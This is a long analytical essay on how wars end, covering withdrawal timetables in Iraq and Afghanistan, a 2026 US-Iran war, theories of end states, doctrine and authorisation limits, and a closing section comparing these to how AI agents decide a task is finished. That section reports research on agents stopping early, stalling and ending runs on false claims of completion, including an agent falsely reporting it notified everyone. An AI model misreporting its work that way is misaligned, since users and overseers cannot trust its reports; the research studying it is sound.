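For most of the Iraq war George W. Bush rejected timetables, and in May 2007 he vetoed a spending bill that contained one. But in November 2008 he accepted an agreement with Iraq that required American combat troops to leave the cities by 30 June 2009 and all American forces to leave the country by 31 December 2011.

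The dates came mainly from the Iraqi side. The United Nations mandate for the foreign troops was about to expire, and Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki needed an agreement that his parliament and voters would accept. Critics of deadlines tend to overlook that, in this case, the United States had to accept one for its troops to stay at all. Accepting it was also easier for Bush than it would have been two years earlier, because violence had already fallen steeply.

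The Americans met both dates. Insurgents did not take the announcement as a signal to attack, and civilian deaths kept falling until the troops left. The survivors of al-Qaeda in Iraq may have been waiting for the Americans to leave, but this is harder to judge because they recovered largely in Syria's civil war.

The effect on the Iraqi government was worse. Once it knew the Americans were leaving, it had even less reason to heed their advice about Sunnis, and Maliki moved against his Sunni vice president as soon as they had gone.

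In the United States, the agreement made the argument over withdrawal much less heated. Obama had won the presidency promising to leave, his Republican predecessor had signed the agreement that set the deadline, and most Americans approved when the troops came home on time. The argument resumed when ISIL took Mosul in 2014, this time over who was to blame for losing Iraq.

### Afghanistan: a date for starting to leave

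Obama tried to combine a date with conditions. Announcing the Afghanistan surge at West Point in December 2009, he told cadets that the extra troops would begin to come home after 18 months, in July 2011, at a pace that would depend on conditions. He argued that without a time frame nobody would feel urgency about working with the Afghan government. He was also speaking to Americans who were tired of the war.

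John McCain and other critics predicted that the Taliban would wait for the withdrawal, but it kept fighting, and the year after the announcement was the deadliest of the war for American troops. The Taliban may have judged that it had to hold its ground against the surge, or that casualties would speed up the withdrawal.

The hoped-for urgency in Kabul did not appear either. Kabul Bank nearly collapsed midway through those 18 months, and President Hamid Karzai shielded some of the people involved. American officials had weakened the message almost at once by stressing that July 2011 was only the start of the withdrawal, so Afghan leaders could choose to take it as a warning or a reassurance.

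The date had more effect in Washington. In June 2011 Obama announced that the surge troops would all leave by the end of the following summer, sooner than his commanders had wanted, and they did. Once a president has named a month, he has to weigh his promise to voters against the conditions for withdrawal, and his commanders know this. Obama later set a date for ending the whole mission but abandoned it, and about 8,400 troops were still in Afghanistan when he left office.

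### From conditions to a calendar

In August 2017 Donald Trump announced the opposite policy. American troops would leave when conditions on the ground allowed, not on a timetable, and enemies would never learn the date. He added several thousand troops. This was the clearest test of the conditions approach, because the Taliban had no date to wait for.

The Taliban kept fighting, and the government's share of districts continued to slip. The real deadline probably depended on Trump's patience. By late 2018 his diplomats were talking directly to the Taliban, and on 29 February 2020 the two sides signed an agreement in Doha. The Diplomat's *Biden Announces Plan for US Exit From Afghan War* (2021) notes that an administration that had insisted on a "conditions-based" withdrawal then followed a timetable. It calls the conditions "a white whale, unobtainable", and a fig leaf for failure.

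The Doha agreement set both dates and conditions, but did not give them equal weight. According to PBS's *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020), the United States would cut its troops from about 13,000 to 8,600 within four to five months, and withdraw the rest within 14 months if the Taliban met counter-terrorism conditions. UPI (2020) gives the first deadline as 135 days. Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, promised to "calibrate the pace of our withdrawal to their actions". But the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and the Taliban sign accord to end war in Afghanistan* (2020) reports that the first cut only returned the force to its level under Obama, undoing Trump's increase. The United States had therefore committed itself to very little until the second stage.

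An observer could check the American commitments by counting soldiers and looking at a calendar, but the Taliban's commitments were much vaguer. The *Agreement for Bringing Peace to Afghanistan* (2020), as reproduced by the UN Security Council, begins with guarantees that nobody would use Afghan soil against the security of the United States and its allies. Under these guarantees, the Taliban "will send a clear message" to al-Qaeda and others that they have no place in the country. Sending a message is easy, and it is nearly impossible to prove that somebody has not sent one. The Taliban also agreed to start talks with other Afghans, but a ceasefire was only an item on the agenda, so they could keep attacking the Afghan army without clearly breaking the deal. The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement, although it had to release up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners.

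Under these terms, attacks on American troops might have delayed the withdrawal, so the Taliban largely stopped them but kept attacking Afghans. The Americans also cut back their operations. SIGAR counted 7,423 American air strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, with almost half of the 2020 strikes in the two months before the signing. The force fell to 8,600 troops weeks ahead of schedule and to 2,500 by January 2021, when the talks between Afghans had made little progress. The withdrawal sped up even though Pompeo's calibration would have meant slowing it.

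### Biden's decision

Biden inherited a withdrawal deadline of 1 May 2021 and a force too small to do much. He could keep the deadline, miss it while demanding that the Taliban do more, or set his own date without conditions. On 14 April he announced that the withdrawal would begin by 1 May and finish by 11 September.

In *Remarks by President Biden on the Way Forward in Afghanistan* (2021), Biden refused to keep extending the American presence in the hope of "ideal conditions for the withdrawal". He said he was the fourth president to preside over the war and would not pass it to a fifth. The day before, a senior administration official had told reporters that the president saw a conditions-based approach as a way of staying forever (White House, *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Afghanistan*, 2021).

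This argument describes the record well. For most of twenty years, American presidents had tied withdrawal to conditions, the conditions had mostly moved further from being met, and no review had ended in a decision to accept a more modest goal. Biden's other argument fits his timing less well. According to Defense Priorities' *Annotated remarks by President Biden on the way forward in Afghanistan* (2021), a copy of the speech with commentary by a think tank that favours military restraint, he said the United States had gone in to stop attacks on its homeland, and "We accomplished that objective." He also cited bin Laden's death. If those were the conditions, they had been met for nearly a decade, and he was applying an end state that every administration, including the one he served as vice president, had treated as insufficient.

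The senior generals disagreed with Biden. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, later testified that he had recommended keeping 2,500 troops and expected the Afghan army to collapse without them. Biden answered that the Taliban would resume killing Americans once the deadline passed, and 2,500 troops would then need reinforcements. Nobody can test this prediction, but he had reason to make it, because the previous year's lull in attacks depended on the American promise to leave.

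On 8 July Biden moved the end of the mission forward to 31 August. His commanders had advised him to move fast once he had decided to withdraw, a view he summed up as "speed is safety" in *Remarks on United States Military Operations in Afghanistan* (Biden, 2021). In the same remarks he called a complete Taliban takeover highly unlikely, but Kabul fell 38 days later.

The speed of the withdrawal protected the departing troops for most of the summer, but it also removed the contractors who kept the Afghan air force flying. SIGAR named the Doha agreement and Biden's withdrawal announcement together as the main immediate cause of the army's collapse. Soldiers who had not received food or pay saw no reason to die for a government that the United States had given up on. Leaving on a fixed date regardless of conditions encourages the ally's soldiers to stop fighting too.

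The evidence on the original objective is mixed. In July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor as al-Qaeda's leader, on the balcony of a house in central Kabul. The Taliban had not kept him out, so they had not met the main condition of the Doha agreement. But the United States carried out the strike from outside the country, as Biden had said it could.

### The case against exit strategies

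Some critics think leaders are wrong to focus on exit strategies. Gideon Rose argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1998 that the fashion for them distracted leaders from their actual strategy. RealClearHistory's *Here's Why You Need an Exit Strategy for War* (2019) summarises his argument and a similar one that David Kampf published in 2019. Kampf argues that leaders need no exit strategy until withdrawal is close, and that planning one earlier takes attention away from the fighting. He thinks they should judge an intervention by whether it achieved its initial objectives, even if those gains do not last.

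Bosnia was the obvious example when Rose wrote. In 1995 Bill Clinton had told Americans that their troops would be home in about a year. He extended the mission once and then, in December 1997, dropped the deadline. The peace held, partly because the troops stayed, and NATO handed over to a European force in 2004. Withdrawing on the promised date would have done real damage.

According to the reply in War on the Rocks, leaders have seldom thought much about exits before going to war, with Vietnam, Afghanistan and Syria as examples. On this evidence, too much exit planning cannot be what went wrong. Kampf's standard also counts some odd cases as successes. Judged by initial objectives, the United States won in Afghanistan in December 2001 and in Iraq in April 2003, and anyone who accepts that still has to explain why troops stayed for years afterward.

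Rose's later work is closer to his critics' views than his 1998 article suggests. *How Wars End* (Rose, 2011), which is dedicated "To the victims of bad planning", examines the choices that presidents and their advisers faced in the final stages of America's major wars. Rose told HistoryNet in an interview that leaders neglect planning for the aftermath because they focus obsessively on the fighting.

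The two positions fit together if an exit strategy means a plan for getting the troops out and an end state means a plan for what they should leave behind. Rose objected to exit strategies displacing end states, as happened in Bosnia. Most of the failures in Iraq and Afghanistan came from having no usable plan of either kind. A government that has settled on an end state can keep troops abroad for a long time and still know what they are there to achieve. If it has only a departure date, it may withdraw on time and still leave disorder behind.

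### Iran, 2026: a war that ended several times

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Trump kept the decision about when to stop entirely to himself. He named a long list of aims in the first week. In June, with a preliminary deal in place, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, compared those aims with the results.

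| Aim | Situation in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's ballistic missiles | A month into the war, US sources thought a third were destroyed and another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried. Iran still fired on Kuwait, Bahrain and Israel in June |
| Cripple its conventional forces | US commanders reported 161 naval vessels destroyed and 82% of air defences knocked out, yet Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz |
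| Make sure it never has a nuclear weapon | US intelligence put the time needed to build one at under a year, the same as before the war |
| End its support for armed groups abroad | The groups were weaker, largely because of earlier Israeli attacks. Iran showed no willingness to stop |
| "Unconditional surrender" and an "acceptable" new leader | The supreme leader was dead, and his son had replaced him |

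The Americans came closest to achieving the aims that bombing could bring about, and made little progress on those that needed Iran's consent. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz also became a new and urgent American demand. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes through the strait, and ships had used it freely before the war.

On the basis of these results, Trump told supporters in June that "we ended the war with Iran today", according to The Yeshiva World's *TRUMP DECLARES* (2026). On 14 June he announced that the deal to end it was complete, as Scripps News' *Trump says deal to end war with Iran is complete* (2026) reported. Two days earlier it was still unclear whether any agreement would settle the nuclear programme, the missiles or the strait, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* (2026). But the memorandum that the two governments signed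 on 18 June postponed the hardest conditions and set a 60-day deadline for negotiating a final agreement.

Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records how quickly the ceasefire broke down. American forces struck Iran again on 26 June, after an alleged Iranian drone attack on a merchant ship. On 8 July they hit 80 targets, Iran attacked American bases in return, and Trump said the ceasefire "is over". Ten days later, Iran stopped carrying out its side of the memorandum. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without an agreement, and Trump turned to sanctions.

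Nobody had announced a date for leaving, but the American midterm elections of 3 November in effect set one. *Iran, US still far apart on deal* (Hafezi and Choukeir, 2026) reported that the unpopular war was a key factor in the vote. Trump's party did very badly, and within days he was saying that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). Iran's leaders may not have been waiting for the vote, but they would have lost nothing by doing so.

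Trump then stopped tying victory to any condition. On 9 November, Euronews reported his claim that the United States had won the war, along with the Secretary of State's admission that talks were stuck (*Trump says US has 'won' Iran war as Rubio reports no progress*, 2026). Three days later Trump said the United States needed no deal, and that the end was "just a question of when we want to end it", according to CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site*. Inspectors still could not enter the underground plant at Isfahan, where they thought highly enriched uranium was buried. Oil cost about $96 a barrel, up from about $72 before the war. Nicastro's *Iran War Day 273* (2026) quoted Trump on 27 November as saying that victory would come "whenever I want it".

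He is right that he can order American forces to stop at any time, and stopping may be his best choice given how far off the original aims are. But shipowners and their insurers have to decide for themselves whether the war is over, and he cannot order tankers through the strait. In early December, CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported Iranian claims that ships were still striking mines there despite American protection.

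## Whether open-ended campaigns should have an end state at all

By late November 2026 Donald Trump was treating victory over Iran as something he could declare at will, which left the war without an end state. Some strategists and military planners think many campaigns never had a real one. They argue that the political problems behind most wars have no natural end, and that opponents keep reacting, so a goal set at the start means something different a few years later. Rivalries between states also outlast individual wars. They conclude that planners should use end states only for single operations, which do finish, and adjust a campaign for as long as the policy needs it.

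Much of this is true, but it doesn't show that a government can fight without deciding what would make it stop.

### Problems with no stopping rule

Part of the argument comes from *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), in which Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, asked why city planners who had been so good at paving streets and laying sewers were doing badly with poverty and crime. They called the first kind of problem "tame" and the second "wicked", meaning hard to pin down. A wicked problem has no stopping rule like checkmate in chess, so a planner working on poverty stops when time, money or patience runs out, and calls the result good enough.

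Rittel and Webber gave three reasons why wicked problems have no stopping rule. People find out what a wicked problem consists of by trying to solve it, so nobody can list in advance what a full solution would include. There is no test for whether they have understood the problem well enough. And its chains of cause and effect never end, so a planner can always do a little better with more effort.

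All three reasons apply to the American war in Afghanistan, where each aim led to another and nobody could say when they had understood enough about the country's politics. Richard Boucher's "good enough" resembles Rittel and Webber's account of how planners stop. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine makes the related argument that a problem-solving style risked treating symptoms in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya.

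The comparison fails when the opponent can surrender. The fighting stopped when Japan surrendered in 1945, but a city trying to end poverty has no opponent to sign a treaty with. *Defining Endless Wars* (Sterman, 2021), a report for the think tank New America, quotes the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that even if fighting broke out again, a peace treaty would put out many sparks that might otherwise have gone on smouldering. *How do wars end*, from the French defence ministry's research institute IRSEM, points out that the two sides negotiate while still fighting and can use force to improve their terms, so a treaty is not a clean stopping rule. Still, it gives both sides an event that they recognise as the end. Terrorist networks often have no government that could sign a treaty and make its followers obey, so Rittel and Webber's argument fits wars against them best.

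Governments also choose their war aims, whereas a city doesn't choose whether to have poor people. Sterman separates "disruptive" aims, such as rescuing particular hostages or stopping an army's advance, from "transformative" ones that require a society to change. Disruptive aims are mostly tame problems, though they can still fail. George H. W. Bush's aims in 1991 included a tame problem, getting Iraq out of Kuwait, and a wicked one, making the Persian Gulf stable.

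Rittel and Webber said that planners can stop work on a wicked problem, but that the reason for stopping comes from outside the problem. If so, a military staff cannot find the right end state for such a problem through more analysis. Political leaders have to decide how much is enough, and they can do so before the war or twenty years into it.

### Strategy without a last act

The historian Lawrence Freedman objects to the way planners reason backwards from a goal. In a talk on his history of strategy, *Strategy* (2013), he traced the modern idea to Napoleon's time, when theorists came to hope that the right analysis would produce a decisive victory. Napoleon's defeat of the Russian army at Borodino in 1812 settled little, because it left him stranded deep inside a hostile country, unsure what to do next.

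Freedman describes a plan as a sequence in which each move builds on the last until it reaches the desired outcome. That can work in engineering, but it seldom works with other people, including colleagues. He would start from the problem at hand and look for a way to the next step. Once the strategist gets there, the possibilities will have changed, and the strategist may have to settle for less. He compares strategy to a soap opera, which has no final act, because every outcome brings a new problem. A party that wins an election, for example, then has to run the country.

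Freedman's example of good strategy is Winston Churchill in 1940, who concentrated on surviving and on bringing in the Americans. Churchill could not have written a plan for defeating Germany that summer. But he had told Parliament in May that his aim was victory, and in January 1943 Franklin Roosevelt, with Churchill beside him, announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. The Allies had an end state long before they knew how to reach it. Freedman makes a good case against detailed plans that run to the end of a war, but a government can have an end state without one.

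Everett Dolman, who has taught strategy to American air force officers, goes further in *Pure Strategy* (2005), saying that the first thing a strategist must discard is the idea of victory. Winning, he argues, requires an end condition that somebody can check, and such conditions belong to tactics, where battles have limits in time and space. States go on dealing with each other after every war, so the purpose of strategy is "continuing advantage", which a defeat can sometimes serve. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional reading website, quotes him as writing that in strategy there is "no so-called end state".

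Dolman's main example is Joseph Stalin. He argues that by the end of 1943 Stalin could see that Germany would lose and had shifted his aim from winning the war to dominating the peace. The Red Army pushed for Berlin, and Eastern Europe came under Soviet control. Dolman adds that it may take centuries to establish who really won the Second World War.

That last remark points to a weakness in his view. If a strategy can never be finally judged, no strategist can ever fail, and a government could defend any war as part of a longer contest. Dolman has also shown only that relations between states continue, which doesn't mean that a particular use of force should. Britain and Argentina still disagree about who owns the Falkland Islands, but Britain's campaign to retake them reached its end state in June 1982, when the Argentine garrison surrendered. Britain has kept a much smaller force there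 since then.

### Operations that end and policies that don't

Kendrick, who had run the Joint Staff's war plans division, applies these ideas to American military manuals. He thinks a military end state is "a good servant" for single operations but "an inappropriate master" for relating a campaign to policy.

Kendrick first objects to the manuals' definitions, which described both a campaign and a major operation as a series of actions to achieve strategic and operational objectives. He counted more than 140 sentences in four manuals that treated the two alike. Officers therefore learned to think of a campaign as a very big operation that would finish. They expected to reach the military end state and hand responsibility to somebody else, which Kendrick considers unrealistic. Keeping what an army has won takes continuing effort, and a staff that expects to finish will underestimate that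 effort. The invasion of Iraq supports his view, since Tommy Franks and Donald Rumsfeld stopped the reinforcements once American troops were in Baghdad, as if the fall of the regime were the end.

Kendrick's examples from the Second World War support his argument less well. He is right that the Normandy landings and the defence of the Ardennes were steps in a larger Allied effort, and that what mattered after each one was adapting to the next. But the larger effort had a stopping condition, Germany's unconditional surrender, which both generals and voters understood. American troops stayed on in Germany, as Kendrick would expect, but by then they were doing a different job, for which political leaders made new decisions.

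He also warns that political aims tend to grow after a success, which creates a danger of overreach. Korea in 1950 is the classic case. United Nations forces went in to push the North Koreans back over the 38th parallel. After the landing at Inchon in September turned the war around, Harry Truman's government decided to unify the country by force. China then entered the war, and by the following summer the front was back near the parallel. Officers who adapt to new political aims offer little protection against this. With a written end state, somebody would at least have had to argue openly for changing it.

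Kendrick leaves the decision to stop to policymakers but gives them no test to apply. He notes instead that in the most successful cases the United States has permanently kept troops and close relations in place.

### What the Pentagon changed and NATO kept

Kendrick helped to develop the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Concept for Integrated Campaigning* (2018), so his essay is not independent of the new official thinking. The Joint Chiefs wrote that American doctrine since the early 1990s had taken the Gulf War of 1991 as its model, and that later wars had not fit that model. The "great lesson", they wrote, was that dominating an enemy on the battlefield does not automatically achieve the political aim. Gains would need "follow through", with careful transitions over years or even decades.

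The concept paper defines integrated campaigning by its purpose, the "achievement and maintenance of policy aims". Maintenance was the new part. A footnote explains that the drafters preferred the verb "campaigning" to the noun "campaign" because competition often endures, whereas the official definition of a campaign limited it to a given time and space. They had rivals such as China and Russia in mind. China had built artificial islands in disputed waters without giving the United States a reason to open fire, and an army that recognised only peace and war had no good category for such actions.

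There was also a bureaucratic motive. In the summer of 2016, regional commanders told the drafters that they struggled to get resources for countering such rivals unless they could tie the request to a specific war plan. Treating competition as a continuous campaign made those requests easier to justify, whether or not it also improved strategy.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Competition Continuum* (2019), a short doctrine note that is explicitly not authoritative, told planners to adopt a mindset of "campaigning rather than of campaigns". It argues that fixed phases and definite military end states would not have captured the Cold War and would be no more useful in rivalries likely to last for decades. In these rivalries, the armed forces are always "in the process of winning or losing". The note gives terms for telling commanders how hard to compete. The table lists those for dealing with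 adversaries and adds whether a staff could ever report the job finished.

| Instruction | What the forces are to do | Could a staff report it finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat | Impose the desired objectives on the adversary | Yes |
| Deny | Frustrate the adversary's objectives | Only if the adversary gives them up |
| Degrade | Cut its ability and will as far as resources and risk allow | No, because next year brings new resources |
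| Disrupt | Interrupt its activities for a time | Yes, but the activities can resume |
| Enhance | Gain relative advantage without a war | No, there is always more to gain |
| Manage | Keep the present advantage and stop further enemy gains | No, it lasts as long as the rival does |
| Delay | Get the best result that limited means allow | No |

Of the seven, only "defeat" reliably comes to an end. Outside armed conflict, the lack of an end does little harm. A commander ordered to manage a rivalry can report every year that the rival has gained nothing, achieving the order each year without ever finishing it. In a war, "degrade" has the same fault as "reduce" in the 2009 mission statement for Afghanistan.

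The note's historical examples also had endings. Its box on the Great Game, the nineteenth-century contest between Britain and Russia over Central Asia, closes with the border settlement of 1895. The Cold War had something like an end state from the start. George Kennan, the American diplomat who made the public case for containing the Soviet Union in 1947, expected containment to lead to the break-up or gradual mellowing of Soviet power. He set no phases or date, so a staff could not have planned backwards from that outcome, but American leaders could recognise it when it arrived.

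The Joint Chiefs of Staff put part of this thinking into doctrine. Regional commands had been writing standing plans for their theatres since 2010, meant to organise work with foreign armed forces over five years (NDU Press, 2025). Under the 2020 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, objectives guide these campaign plans, which have no end state. But the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* still gives "attaining the military end state" as a purpose of operational planning in general.

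The two are compatible. A Pacific commander might work every year on an objective such as keeping South Korea's forces able to fight alongside American ones. If North Korea attacked, a separate war plan with its own military end state would take over, and after the war the command would return to its yearly objectives. This is close to Kendrick's division between servant and master. It leaves out long, low-level uses of force inside a standing campaign, such as years of air strikes on a militant group, which fall between the two.

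NATO kept the end state when it reissued its planning doctrine in June 2026, along with sections on transition, termination and termination criteria. The new edition adopts much of the same thinking about rivals, referring to a "continuum of competition" and covering the alliance's peacetime vigilance. But NATO still includes attaining the end state in its definition of the "comprehensive approach", the combined use of political, military and civilian means.

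One likely reason for the difference is that 32 governments have to agree before NATO starts an operation, and a government lending troops wants to know what they are for and when they will come home. An American president can change the aim without anybody's permission. But a doctrine that requires end states doesn't make missions short. NATO troops entered Kosovo in June 1999 and were still there more than 25 years later. Few people call that an endless war, because there is very little fighting and Kosovo's government wants them to stay.

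### The complaint about endless war

Sterman's definition of endless war doesn't depend on how long a war has lasted. A war takes on an endless character, he writes, when a country adopts objectives that it cannot achieve and is also in no danger of being defeated. Nothing in the war itself will then make the country stop. He is playing on two meanings of "end", since a war without achievable ends, or aims, will also lack an end in time.

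This definition doesn't depend on troop numbers, so bringing soldiers home does not by itself finish an endless war. The United States withdrew from Iraq in 2011 and was bombing there again in 2014. The definition also doesn't cover every long deployment. American troops have been in South Korea since 1950, but their main aim since the armistice has been to deter another invasion, which they achieve every day. The defenders of campaigning have a strong argument in cases like this, but Sterman is writing about wars in which American forces regularly kill people.

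In those wars, the lack of a stopping condition puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to leave, and there will always be some reason to stay. If a government has written down what would make it stop, officials who want to go on after that point must explain why. Sterman found an example in James Jeffrey, Trump's envoy for Syria, who said that whenever the president was inclined to pull out after the defeat of the Islamic State, he and his colleagues came up with "five better arguments for why we needed to stay". The arguments worked both times. Jeffrey also admitted concealing from Trump how many troops were in Syria.

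Jeffrey thought a stalemate that blocked Iran and Russia was a good outcome, and it might have been. But blocking them had little to do with the Islamic State, which American troops had gone to Syria to fight, and Congress had not voted on that goal.

Without a stated condition it can also be impossible to tell whether a war is over. When Sterman wrote in January 2021, the last reported American drone strike in Pakistan was more than two years old. The government might have achieved its aims, abandoned them or paused, as it had in Yemen, where it struck once in 2002 and not again until 2009.

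Some critics reply that few Americans die in such wars and that regular raids keep the enemy weak, an approach Israeli strategists call "mowing the grass". Sterman answers that nobody can add up a war's losses before it ends. By 2021 the small American force in Syria had exchanged fire with Russian mercenaries, Iranian-backed militias and Turkish-backed rebels, and any of those clashes might have escalated. He concedes that fighting on without an end in sight can be reasonable for people who would otherwise face destruction. The Iraqi government was in that position in 2014, because it was fighting on its own territory and could not withdraw.

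Sterman argues as an advocate, and his research was supported by the Charles Koch Institute, which favours a more restrained foreign policy. But his evidence on Syria comes from Jeffrey's own account.

An end state can be worse than none, as it was in the war on terrorism. George W. Bush told Congress in September 2001 that the war would not end until every terrorist group of global reach had been "found, stopped and defeated", so any surviving member of any such group was evidence that the condition was unmet. Trump ran into the same difficulty when he announced that the Islamic State was completely defeated. The group had lost its territory, which was a real achievement and a plausible place to stop, but he had promised to destroy it, and his critics could point to the fighters who remained. Most of the endless wars Sterman describes had unreachable end states, so his evidence supports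 a modest stopping condition and gives some support to Kendrick's view that grand ones do harm.

### Stopping without a full end state

A government that doesn't define a full end state can still set interim objectives, limit its spending, or choose dates when its authority to fight expires unless renewed.

Interim objectives come closest to what Freedman and Kendrick recommend. A commander might have a year to drive a militant group out of one valley, after which political leaders reassess. The commander knows what to do, and an observer can check whether it was done. But a series of achievable objectives can go on forever, as when each raid on a training camp succeeds and the camp is rebuilt. Sterman sees this as the usual trouble with disruptive aims, because the government secretly wanted the conditions that produced the camp to change. Interim objectives therefore need some rule for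 the series as a whole.

A cost limit provides a stopping point. Rittel and Webber observed that planners stop when the money runs out, so leaders can decide beforehand how much money there is. In 2000, when Congress funded a large programme of aid to Colombia's army and police, it capped the American military presence there at 500 people. It raised the cap to 800 four years later, but that took a public vote, and the United States never ended up fighting the war itself.

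A cap may force a government to quit just short of success. A simple calculation shows when that worry is reasonable. Suppose a war costs $50 billion a year, and officials think it is equally likely to be unwinnable or to be winnable with a 30% chance of success each year. The chance of success in the first year is then 15%, so fighting for that year makes sense if success is worth more than about $333 billion (50 ÷ 0.15).

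Suppose five years pass without success. If the war was winnable, the chance of five failures in a row was 0.7^5, or about 17%, and if it was unwinnable, failure was certain. The probability that the war is winnable has dropped from 50% to about 14% (0.17 ÷ 1.17). The chance of success in the sixth year is only about 4%, so success would have to be worth almost $1.2 trillion to justify fighting that year. A government that valued success at $1 trillion should have fought through the fifth year and then stopped, and it could have calculated this before the war began.

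In this calculation, each failed year matters as evidence about the war, and the money already spent is irrelevant. In practice, officials can avoid the conclusion by arguing that the last strategy was wrong and that a new one resets the odds. Sometimes they are right, as Bush arguably was about the surge in Iraq. But every new general in Afghanistan could make the same argument, and most of them did. Leaders who set a limit in advance should also decide what kind of change would justify lifting it.

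With a fixed date for re-approval, a campaign ends by default rather than continuing. The authorisation Congress passed in September 2001 for war against those responsible for the attacks had no expiry date. Presidents relied on it for two decades, including against the Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. They needed no new vote to keep fighting, but to stop them, Congress would have had to pass a repeal that a president could veto. Barbara Lee, the only member of either house to vote against the authorisation, had warned of an open-ended war with neither an exit strategy nor a focused target. Sterman wants both public authorisations and clear objectives. An expiry date would go further, because the war would lose its legal basis if no majority voted to continue it.

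Germany shows how such a system works over a long war. Its parliament, the Bundestag, must approve armed deployments abroad, and normally does so for about a year at a time, with a ceiling on the number of soldiers. It first approved troops for the international force in Afghanistan in December 2001 and kept renewing the mandate until the Americans left in 2021. The ceiling rose to 5,350 in 2010 and later fell to 1,300. Ministers had to defend the mission in public every time, and each vote made it clear whether Germany was still taking part.

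But the Bundestag never refused. Each vote covered only one more year, leaving would have meant abandoning allies, and members never agreed in advance on a result that would lead them to vote no. Re-approval alone gave Germany regular debates about the war but no means of ending its involvement. It would have been a stronger check if each mandate had named an interim objective for the coming year and the government had agreed beforehand not to ask for another mandate if the troops missed it.

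The United Nations has had the same experience with peacekeepers. The Security Council sent a force to Cyprus in March 1964 for three months and has renewed it ever since. It sent an interim force to southern Lebanon in 1978 and voted in August 2025 to extend that mission one last time, to the end of 2026. The peacekeepers had not restored the Lebanese state's full authority in the south, which was part of their original task. The United States wanted the mission closed, and because the mandate was about to expire, the other members needed American consent to extend it.

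## How AI agents decide that a task is finished

A developer can cap the number of steps an AI agent may take, much as the UN Security Council can end a peacekeeping mission by letting its mandate expire. But the cap is usually a safeguard, and the agent normally stops when the model signals that the task is finished, often without anyone checking. This is like leaving the field commander to declare that the end state has been reached.

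### The loop and what ends it

Suppose someone asks an agent to move a meeting to Friday and notify everyone invited. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, sends the model this request and a list of tools it may use, such as a program that edits the calendar. The model responds with a tool call. The runtime runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the request, and sends it all back to the model, which produces its next call. This repeats until one of four things ends it.

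| What ends the loop | Where the signal comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies without calling a tool | The model | OpenAI's and Anthropic's kits for building agents |
| The model calls a special "finished" tool or writes an agreed phrase | The model | Hugging Face's smolagents |
| A counter or budget runs out | The runtime | Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, after five rounds by default |
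| A check finds that the task's condition holds | The runtime, or a separate verifier | Dify, where the developer writes the condition |

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, looked up how the loop ends in 17 widely used frameworks, the ready-made code from which developers build agents. In 13, the normal signal is something the model generates. In three, the runtime decides, and the documentation of the last one describes a cap but not how a run normally ends. The researchers chose the frameworks for variety, and developers change the default settings, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate for all agents. They also read the source code of five agent programs inside finished products, including a home-automation system and a coding agent. All five used tool calls to decide whether to continue.

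Letting the model decide when a task is finished is convenient because it works for any task. If the runtime decides instead, somebody has to write down what "finished" means for each task. For the meeting, that might be that the calendar shows Friday and every participant has received a message.

Six of the 13 frameworks treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the run. But an agent may reply in plain text because it has finished, given up or wants to ask a question. OpenHands, a system for coding agents, marks any such run as "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task. It has a separate "stuck" status, but a run that stops calling tools halfway through the task still counts as complete. Officials in Afghanistan faced a similar ambiguity in districts where attacks had fallen.

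The stopping rule also affects how much work gets done. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 12 simulated two-step tasks, with 576 attempts under each rule. When the runtime required a progress marker in every message, the agents completed the task in 41% of attempts. Only 1.6% of attempts ended on a false claim of completion, but 23% ended because a message lacked the marker. When the runtime stopped at any reply without a tool call, the agents completed the task in 54% of attempts, and 46% stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted.

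The researchers also had the runtime check the state of the task itself and prompt the model to continue if any work remained. Completion reached 81% when the prompt also allowed the model to use default values for missing details. Without that permission it was 41%, so much of the improvement came from the wording.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, define both errors formally. They convert the record of an agent's run into a graph with one node for each step, and treat each kind of failure as a broken rule about that graph. An agent commits "premature termination" when

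not goalMet(output_last, endReq(H)).

Here H is the history of the run, endReq extracts the end conditions from the instructions, and goalMet checks whether the agent's last output, output_last, satisfies them. An agent that moves the meeting and finishes without mentioning the participants has stopped too early.

The opposite error is a "termination miss", which occurs when the run contains a final output n_f such that

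|N_post| > 0 and continued(n_f, N_post).

N_post is the set of steps the agent took after its final answer, and *continued* indicates whether it kept reasoning or calling tools in those steps. An agent that reports that it has moved the meeting and notified everyone, and then sends the invitations again, has failed to stop when the task was finished.

Both definitions are narrower than the errors they describe. The test for stopping early is based on what the agent wrote, so an agent that falsely reports having notified everyone could pass it. It also works only if the instructions include end conditions, and a request to "sort out my calendar" has none. The test for carrying on too long applies only from the final answer onward, so it would not catch an agent that completes the job and keeps working without ever giving an answer. The paper's informal description is broader and covers any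 steps "beyond task completion".

Language models carry out the judging functions, and they are not very good at it. Bi and colleagues planted ten kinds of failure in runs that had originally succeeded and kept 303 of the altered runs. Their system named the right kind of failure in 42 to 46% of these, compared with about 20% for a model that read the whole record. Because the researchers planted the failures, their data don't measure how often agents stop too early or too late when left alone.

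### Whether agents can report how far along they are

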